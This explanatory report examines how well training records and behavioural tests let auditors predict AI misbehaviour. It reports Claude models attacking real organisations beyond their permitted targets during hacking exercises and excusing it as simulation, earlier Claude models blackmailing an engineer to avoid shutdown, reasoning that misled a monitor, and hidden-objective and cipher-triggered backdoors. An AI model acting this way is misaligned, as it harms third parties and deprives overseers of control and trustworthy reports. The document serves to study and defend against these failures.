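The compiler bug differed in that the code Anthropic's engineers wrote was reasonable. On Google's TPUs, one of several kinds of chip that run Claude, the program computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the software that turns code into chip instructions) converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the top token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch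 and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a flaw in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

The flaw appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A short program that triggered it on TPUs gave correct results on CPUs. Nobody could have predicted the flaw from Claude's code alone. The change history would have helped a little, because the removal of an old workaround is a good reason to request extra tests on the TPUs themselves.

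Anthropic had stronger causal evidence for the confirmed cases than OpenAI had about GPT-4o's rewards. Engineers can change one piece of serving code without changing the weights, and Anthropic had a short program that reproduced the compiler error. The diagnosis is less certain for Sonnet 4, where Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug and rolled back the change as a precaution.

### Grok's outdated instructions

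On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's statement that an update the previous night had changed code upstream of the chatbot and unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI had been much less specific two months earlier, after Grok made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. The company blamed an employee for bypassing code review but did not disclose what the employee had changed.

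According to an account quoted in Willison (2025), xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, and traced the cause to three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. When the post was hateful, Grok followed these instructions by being hateful too.

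A person who read those lines beforehand could have predicted trouble, because the lines are in plain English and X contains many hateful posts. But that person would have needed the right text. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published on the day of the incident, reported a different change to Grok's system prompt, an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Users connected this instruction with a shift to the right, but it is not among the three lines xAI blamed. When software assembles a prompt from several places, an auditor who reads one file may not see what the model receives. It is safer to request the complete text sent to the model in the live system.

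Ablation is the right method for this question, and it makes xAI's account more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison would. Outsiders still cannot judge the size of each line's effect, because xAI did not say how often Grok wrote offensive replies with and without it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model. xAI's experiments could not rule out the model's role, because removing the lines can show only that they were necessary for the behaviour. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a model with different training might have refused to copy a hateful tone. Giving the same lines to several other models would have tested that.

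### One model with and without its production software

OpenAI measured a much larger effect of surrounding software after the Hugging Face incident. The models in that incident had run without the system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI then built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, replacing a light, generic system prompt with the production harness and system prompt could cut this rate by a factor of more than 100.

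OpenAI's prompts for Codex, its programming agent, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, so someone who read the production prompt could have predicted a reduction. Measuring its size required a test. The test changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result does not show which mattered more. OpenAI's report also names the harness as Codex in one place and ChatGPT in another, and it gives the ratio without the underlying rates.

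Those rates would matter to an auditor. If the original rate were 20%, 10,000 runs would produce 2,000 compromises without the production software and up to 20 with it, which is still a lot. If the original rate were 0.1%, the same reduction would leave at most one compromise per 100,000 runs.

The result also applies to only one setting. An auditor who tests the finished product learns how it behaves for customers, but developers often run new models internally with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI was doing in July. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An audit of the company's products would not have covered it, and a good result with the production prompt would have been misleading about the internal setting where the damage began.

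### Simulations with a real internet connection

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The prompts described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it realised that the target was real.

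In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anyone who read the prompt and then checked the machine's network access would have found the configuration fault, because the two contradicted each other.

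By 9 September Anthropic had revised its view of the models. The July account had relied on Claude's chain of thought, which regularly called the real internet a simulation, and Anthropic now says it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. But during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

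The September assessment comes closest of these reports to a controlled rerun. Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, edited the input and counted how often the models continued as before.

| Model | Text added to the transcript | Reruns in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the target is an established business | 67% |
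| Claude Opus 4.7 | Banner on the target's system forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading pages or data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets, three turns earlier | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same reminder, immediately before | 10% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof made no difference. It seems to have assumed that it had permission, and it mostly stopped when the text stated that it did not. Mythos 5's behaviour depended heavily on where the reminder appeared, so an auditor who found a scope rule in the instructions could not assume that the model would still follow it many steps later. In a separate experiment, signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to state that it was real, but did not significantly change what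 it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

Anthropic acknowledges that these reruns begin after the model has taken some steps towards the attack, and that a model may continue a pattern it would not have started. Anthropic therefore also built new simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Conditions differed between models because an automated auditor adapted each exercise as it ran, and any model that said it was in a simulation was correct. Still, differences this large are hard to explain by the misconfiguration alone.

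Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5 behaving worse than other models, despite having the training data, the environments and the weights. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused bad behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation, mostly in computer-use tasks where flaws had made the intended solution unavailable. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in a few per cent of episodes. If the rewards were directly encouraging this reasoning, one would expect the rate to rise during training, but it did not. Other models with similar rates also behaved better.

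The investigation also showed that chains of thought can be misleading as an audit record. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Auditors who receive such transcripts should read the actions alone before reading the model's explanation of them.

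### Changes that caused no known failure

All of these investigations started from a problem someone had noticed, which makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. Suppose a developer makes 100 changes in a year and two of them cause failures. A reviewer who flagged both, along with 30 harmless changes, would look impressive in an incident report, but only 2 of the 32 warnings, about 6%, would have been right. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. To tell whether a reward based on user ratings is a good warning sign, a researcher would need the reward settings for all five, including those that went well.

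The reported cases also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible exercise, could not, and broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for this type of failure only, and found no other case as severe. The chain-of-thought error had affected two released models before Anthropic disclosed it.

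Developers also choose which explanation to publish, and a bad prompt or a misconfigured network is less embarrassing than a badly trained model. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its July account even though the correction made its models look worse. Outsiders could check such accounts if developers kept the faulty version and let them rerun it with only the suspected cause removed. This should take little compute for a prompt or a server setting. Testing a reward signal means training a model again, though a smaller model might be enough.

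## Experiments on predicting behaviour from training data

Experimenters can study how training data affects behaviour by fine-tuning two copies of a model on slightly different datasets and comparing the results. Someone investigating a failed model, by contrast, has to work backwards through a training run in which many things changed. The experimenters know every training example, as an auditor with complete and accurate data records would, but some of the results still surprised them.

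### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as one would expect, but they also began giving toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

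Training on secure code had no such effect, nor did training on insecure code requested for educational purposes. A vulnerability scanner would find many flaws in both the educational and the harmful datasets. An auditor would have to read the requests to tell the datasets apart, and then guess that the stated purpose matters this much.

In another version, the training answers were insecure only when a trigger appeared in the user's text. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that these models behaved normally without the trigger but became strongly misaligned when it appeared. Data records are more useful than tests here because an auditor with the dataset could look for text that appears only alongside insecure answers, while a tester would have to find the trigger by chance.

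Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by chance. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The researchers rated the real ones "highly surprising", particularly the models' mentions of Hitler and their anti-human statements. The survey measured surprise at results that the team described, so it doesn't show how often experts would have predicted them from the training data.

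### Why the misalignment spreads

Insecure code was a fairly weak cause of emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes work at Imperial College London in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports all produced it at higher rates. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared obviously wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, with subtly wrong advice that included more technical detail. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment, although a person checking the data would be more likely to miss them.

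OpenAI's researchers explained the spread by proposing that the model learns from the bad answers to act like the sort of character who would give them. They found patterns in the activations that they associated with a "misaligned persona" and could use to control the behaviour. This would also explain why the educational dataset was harmless, since helping a teacher isn't malicious.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. They argue that the harm spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data, as the original model represents them. To test this, they ran the original model on the training prompts, averaged its activations to get a central point c, and measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from it:

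distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c),

where h(x) is the model's activations for prompt x. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then fine-tuned the models and scored how harmful the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, more distant prompts drew less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such pattern (−0.07).

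This is a limited success for prediction. The correlation is between groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual answers would be harder to predict. The calculation uses the original model's activations, so auditors would need white-box access as well as the data. It also predicts only where harm will appear if a dataset causes it, not whether a new dataset will cause harm.

Li and colleagues also found evidence against a single bad persona. In an OLMo model, training on bad medical advice and training on risky financial advice shifted the activations in similar directions (average cosine 0.77). Bad medical advice and insecure code shifted them in unrelated directions (−0.04). Different datasets may bring out different personas, in which case an auditor would need to know which one to expect.

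The form of the data matters as well as the content. Li and colleagues changed the format of datasets without changing their content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer functions, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once when the responses in the datasets differed in length, but that this effect disappeared when the researchers equalised the lengths.

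The proportions of different kinds of training data also matter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used datasets that were half ordinary chat, and only one of its six models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. Another factor is how well the model learns the data. In most of the runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose as the model's error on the training data fell. In experiments with synthetic tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had already learned well. A record that reads only "contains some insecure code" would therefore omit most of what an auditor needs.

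How often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers depends on the question. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, but the rate varied widely across the 44 test questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two models with similar overall rates can also differ markedly in which behaviours have changed. An auditor could therefore correctly predict "some misalignment" and still not know what to guard against.

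### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

In these datasets, a careful reader can at least find the bad advice. Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect in 2025, subliminal learning, in which the training data contains no visible sign of the trait that a model acquires. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt about loving cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
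2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often picks cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. It also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning instead of numbers. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

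Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, provide the best explanation so far. The teacher's system prompt has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's activations:

v = average of [activations with the cat prompt − activations with a neutral prompt].

Adding the vector v makes the model more likely to name cats. It also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, for reasons unrelated to cats. A student model trained to reproduce those numbers learns a similar vector, which affects its answers about animals.

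In a toy model, the activations are two numbers, (h₁, h₂), the score for "cat" is h₁, and the score for some numeral is h₁ + h₂. The teacher's prompt adds (1, 0), which raises both scores by 1. Only the extra numerals appear in the student's training data. The smallest change that raises the numeral's score by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which also raises the score for "cat" by 0.5. In a different model, where the numeral's score is h₂ alone, the smallest such change is (0, 1), which reproduces the extra numerals equally well but doesn't change the score for "cat".

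Blank and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, and the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they reversed the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared. Steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait also made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had generated with the same trait. This fits the toy model, in which each network links numbers and animals in its own way.

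Subliminal learning can weaken or disappear when the training settings or the prompt change. Researchers usually produce it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues tried to pass on a preference for wolves from a teacher model to a student. The rate of mentioning wolves rose from a baseline of 8.9% to 50.4% with rank 32, but only to 10.3% with rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Removing the system prompt that the student had seen in training cut the rank-32 figure to 12.9%. Blank and colleagues likewise found the effect only with low-rank training, and not with the simplest training algorithm. An auditor therefore needs the training settings as well as the data to judge the risk, and has to test the model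 with the prompt used in training.

An auditor can learn more here from the record of where the data came from than from the data itself. Reading three-digit numbers won't reveal that the model that wrote them loves cats. But if the record names that model, its system prompt and its relation to the student, the auditor can question the teacher directly. With white-box access, the auditor can also test which traits a steering vector produces in the original model. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found that these traits were mostly the ones that students later acquired.

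Automatic content checks are bad at detecting hidden traits. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), keyword and meaning-based checks predicted a 0% risk for a dataset that creates a bias towards pandas. The paper's own method, which feeds a summary of the data's activations into the model before fine-tuning, predicted 23.2%. The actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. The method's prediction was far too low, but it would have been enough to make an auditor test for the bias.

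Dataset size is a further problem because a small number of documents in a very large dataset can change a model's behaviour (Souly et al., 2025).

### Forecasts by people and by models

Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning became famous because they were surprising, so they are a poor guide to how often experts guess wrong. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They built thousands of small datasets that read like ordinary training data but give a model one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or saying it lives in the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

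Machine learning researchers looked at 64 of these datasets, chosen to range from predictable to surprising, and predicted which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check made 168 predictions, of which 63% were right. A random guess would be right half the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set a harder task. Each of their questions names a model, a dataset and a failure such as deception, and asks whether fine-tuning will clearly increase the failure. The two studies both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, with very different results:

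| Forecaster | Task | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Name any of the eight behaviours the dataset causes | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 86% | 50% |
| Researchers | Name the behaviour the dataset was built to cause | 21% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 57% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Decide whether a given failure will increase | 48.8% | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues' forecaster | Same | 69.7% | 50% |

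The 86% figure overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to predict behaviour from training data. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause. It was also told that every dataset had some effect and was given a list of eight to choose from. In the other study, without that help, it did no better than chance. The researchers also worked under artificial conditions, spending a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset, less than a professional auditor would.

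Chen and colleagues' own forecaster does better by splitting the problem into two steps. First, a language model reads the dataset and scores how strongly it encourages each failure. A formula like the one-input classifier's then combines four numbers: the score for the failure in question, the highest score for any failure, how often that failure appeared in earlier training runs, and how often the model being fine-tuned showed it beforehand. The formula relies almost entirely on the highest score, so it mostly detects that a dataset is bad in general and is less able to predict which failure will follow.

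The test used datasets and models that the forecaster had not seen, including models stronger than any it had learned from. Given one case with a failure and one without, the forecaster ranked the failure as more likely in the correct case about 80% of the time. This is well above chance, but its warnings would often be false. About 22% of cases in the test set were real failures. If the forecaster is right 70% of the time on both kinds of case, then among 100 cases it would correctly flag about 15 of the 22 failures and wrongly flag about 23 of the 78 others, so only about 40% of its warnings would be right.

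The evidence is also narrow. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions. Leading developers use far more data and several stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

Training a small model on the data first may be a better way to look for side effects. Ye and colleagues created their datasets with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. The share fell to 53% among datasets whose effect none of their language-model auditors had guessed, so the method is less reliable for the effects that auditors most need help with. Developers also miss such effects in practice. Ye and colleagues mention a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect that was discovered only after release.

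### Average performance and individual examples

Data records support much better forecasts of average performance. Researchers train a series of small models and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to their loss (their average error in predicting text). A common form is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the small models. They can then estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it.

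The curve can predict average loss because averaging smooths over individual behaviours, but this also makes it of little use to a safety auditor. A harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations hardly changes a model's average loss. The curve also uses the amount of data, not its content, so two datasets of the same size and quality could have the same predicted loss and produce models with different values.

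After training, researchers can work in the other direction and trace a behaviour to the examples that caused it. The influence of an example z is

influence(z) = behaviour after training on all the data − behaviour after training on all the data except z.

Calculating this exactly means training the model again for every example, so researchers estimate it from gradients. If a training step of size η on example z changes the weights slightly, a measure of behaviour Φ changes by about

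−η ∇Φ · ∇L(z),

where L(z) is the model's loss on z, and ∇ stands for how much a quantity shifts as each weight changes. The result is large when the weights that matter for the example also matter for the behaviour. In the one-input classifier, this calculation gives each of dataset A's two examples exactly half of the credit for the first increase in w.

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues applied a related method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Its accuracy at that size is hard to establish, because a direct check would require retraining the model without the suspected examples and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. Researchers can run this check on small datasets.

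Chen and colleagues similarly used their forecasting scores to find and delete harmful-looking rows from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Models trained on the remaining rows did better on multiple-choice tests than models trained on the full dataset, but had mixed results against models trained with the same number of rows deleted at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filtered data and 0.13 with the full data, and the error bars overlapped. This evidence is too weak to show that they had found the rows responsible.

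### Training meant to improve behaviour

Developers also need to predict the effects of data they add to make a model safer. In tests with fictional dilemmas, some earlier Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of training models not to do this. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

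| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples most like the tests barely helped, even though they showed the right action every time. An auditor comparing these datasets would probably have expected them to work best. The advice data looked least like the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives its opinion, yet it matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the text. Training on it also gave the best results on a broader automated check of the model's behaviour, where training directly on test-like examples had brought no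 improvement.

Misbehaviour depended heavily on the quality of the answers in the advice data. In the last preparation step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The description "advice on ethical dilemmas" in a data record would fit both versions of the data.

Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents' benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and never appeared in more realistic tests. Documents about aligned AI made little difference there either. Differences in the later training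 may explain the conflicting results, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment was about avoiding harm while OpenAI's trained reasoning, and neither company tried the other's approach.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. An auditor who sees only the final stage of training could not tell such models apart.

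Trying many methods and keeping what works may be more productive than relying on experts to predict what will work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, let AI agents search for fixes to ten known failures. The best fixes carried over to a new test, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. But the agents could repeatedly test their fixes against benchmarks for each failure, which isn't possible for failures nobody has thought of.

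In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*). This is compatible with the earlier success, since Kutasov and colleagues found out which data generalized by training models on it and testing them.

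Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap was largely responsible for the model's misbehaviour. An auditor with the training data records could have spotted the gap and asked for tests in which the model uses tools, but only the tests would have revealed the blackmail.

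## Experiments that vary the auditor's access

If records help an auditor decide what to test, and tests reveal behaviour, then an auditor who has the records and can run tests should find more than one who has only the records or only the tests. Researchers can check this with an experiment called an auditing game. They plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to people or AI agents who do not know what the behaviour is, and count how often they find it. Because the researchers know which behaviour they planted, they can compare the results of auditors with different kinds of access.

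### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) set the pattern in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to chase high reward in ways its designers would not want, partly by training it on invented documents, and then trained it to conceal this objective from anyone who questioned it. Four teams investigated the model. Three teams had its weights and training data, and they found the objective. The fourth could only send queries and did not find it, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

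The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and no team had only one of these, so their success can't be credited to the weights alone. A team that searched the data might have found the invented documents and had little need for the weights. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with only queries. Every team audited a model that had something wrong with it, so the game did not test whether they would have reported a problem in a harmless one.

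Marks and colleagues also introduced user persona sampling, a behavioural test that later auditors adopted. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

People who have learned the answer cannot play the same game again, so later researchers have mostly used AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

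### Training data as the main evidence

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured how much an auditor can learn from training data alone. OpenAI and other companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can use this to remove a model's safety training. Egler and colleagues asked an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether a fine-tuned model was malicious. The agent audited eight malicious models and five harmless ones, 20 times each with each set of tools, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10 at the end of each audit.

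The table uses AUROC, the chance that a random audit of a malicious model gets a higher score than a random audit of a harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of malicious models that the agent catches if the company accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless ones.

| What the agent could use | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
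| Queries to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Data and queries | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| Data, queries and harmful requests adapted to the attack | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| All tools, including the ability to run code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

The agent did far better with the training data alone than with queries alone, which is direct experimental evidence that a development record helps an auditor. In one attack, the harmful training examples are in a cipher, and the resulting model misbehaves only when a request is in the same cipher, so it passes ordinary safety tests. A tester without the data would have to guess the cipher. The agent worked it out from three rows of the data and used it to send a harmful question to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model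 gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer.

Overall, however, the agent scored lower with both data and queries than with data alone. Extra tools made it more confident about malicious models but also more suspicious of some harmless ones. Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, so some of these false alarms may have reflected real weaknesses.

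Auditors could also miss problems when reading the data. In one dataset only 1% of rows were malicious, so an agent that reads 20 random rows has an 82% chance of seeing none of them. Another dataset relied on subliminal learning and contained only lists of numbers generated by a misaligned teacher model.

The figures in the last column are fragile because the 1% threshold depends on roughly one of the 100 audits of harmless models run with each set of tools. When Egler and colleagues removed only the ability to run code, the share caught fell from 56.2% to 4.2%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.811. The AUROC is more reliable, though it still comes from only 13 models.

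The record was also unusually good, because a company that runs the fine-tuning itself knows that the dataset is complete and was the one used to produce the model in question. An outside auditor of a whole model can rarely be sure of this, and has far more data to read.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied how an auditor's level of access to the model (ℓ), number of queries (n) and computing capacity (p) interact. Their "auditor" is a probe, a small neural network trained to do one auditing job, and p is its number of parameters. At the lowest level, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds the score behind the output or, for a language model, the probabilities of its words. Further levels add the activations of hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. No level includes the weights or the right to retrain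 the model.

They trained probes for every combination of resources and recorded the audit quality, P(ℓ, n, p). Suppose that

P(low access, many queries, p) = P(high access, few queries, p).

Extra queries can substitute for access when different combinations of the two give equal quality. On a chart, these combinations form a level curve, and its slope shows how much of one resource replaces a unit of the other. If the curve runs parallel to one axis, more of that axis's resource does not help. A better method might get more out of the same resources, so P is a lower limit on what an auditor could do with them.

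**Fairness.** In the first audit, the probe estimates how differently a classifier treats two groups:

gap = |average decision for group 1 − average decision for group 0|.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps in approval rate between two groups. Everything needed to calculate the gap is visible from outside the model, so the main difficulty is sampling. If an auditor estimates the gap by counting decisions, splits n queries equally between the groups, and each group has an approval rate of about 50%, the standard error is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100.

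The results for the probes were similar. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, while access to the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. If a company refuses internal access, an auditor can therefore usually make up for it by sending more queries. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but part of this gain comes from the design, because a probe with 100 queries takes in 5,450 numbers, which shrinks the layers of the smaller probes to one or two units.

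In the second audit, the developer manipulates the answers. When the auditor asks about input x, the developer returns the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this test. To make the swaps hard to spot, they chose substitutes that were close to x and got the opposite decision with similar confidence.

Probes that saw only decisions scored an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of their size or number of queries. The two classifiers with identical code show why. If the developer says "reject" for x = 1, that answer is false when w = 3 but honest when w = −3, and the auditor does not know w. Averaged over the other resources, access to the score behind the decision added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, bringing the AUROC to about 0.69. More queries helped up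 to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the decision.

The access an auditor needs depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an easier version of the experiment, the substitute was the nearest input with the opposite decision. Such inputs lie close to the model's decision boundary and get scores near zero, so probes given the score detected the swaps almost perfectly. An auditor who could run the weights would not need a probe, because they could calculate the true response to x and compare it with the one they were given.

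The third audit tested lie detection in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe takes a question and the model's reply as input and classifies the reply as a lie or not. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The table gives AUROC for the largest probes.

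| Auditor's resources | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, text only | 0.614 | 0.791 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.698 |
| 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.904 |
| 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 0.849 | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.983 | 0.924 |
| 3,000 transcripts, plus six hidden layers | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

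On average, an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer does slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. The result varies by model. The extra transcripts help more than the hidden layer for Mistral, the two are about equal for Gemma, and the hidden layer is far better for Qwen. Goyal and colleagues point out that a rule about access that suits one model could therefore be wrong for another. After the first hidden layer, each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

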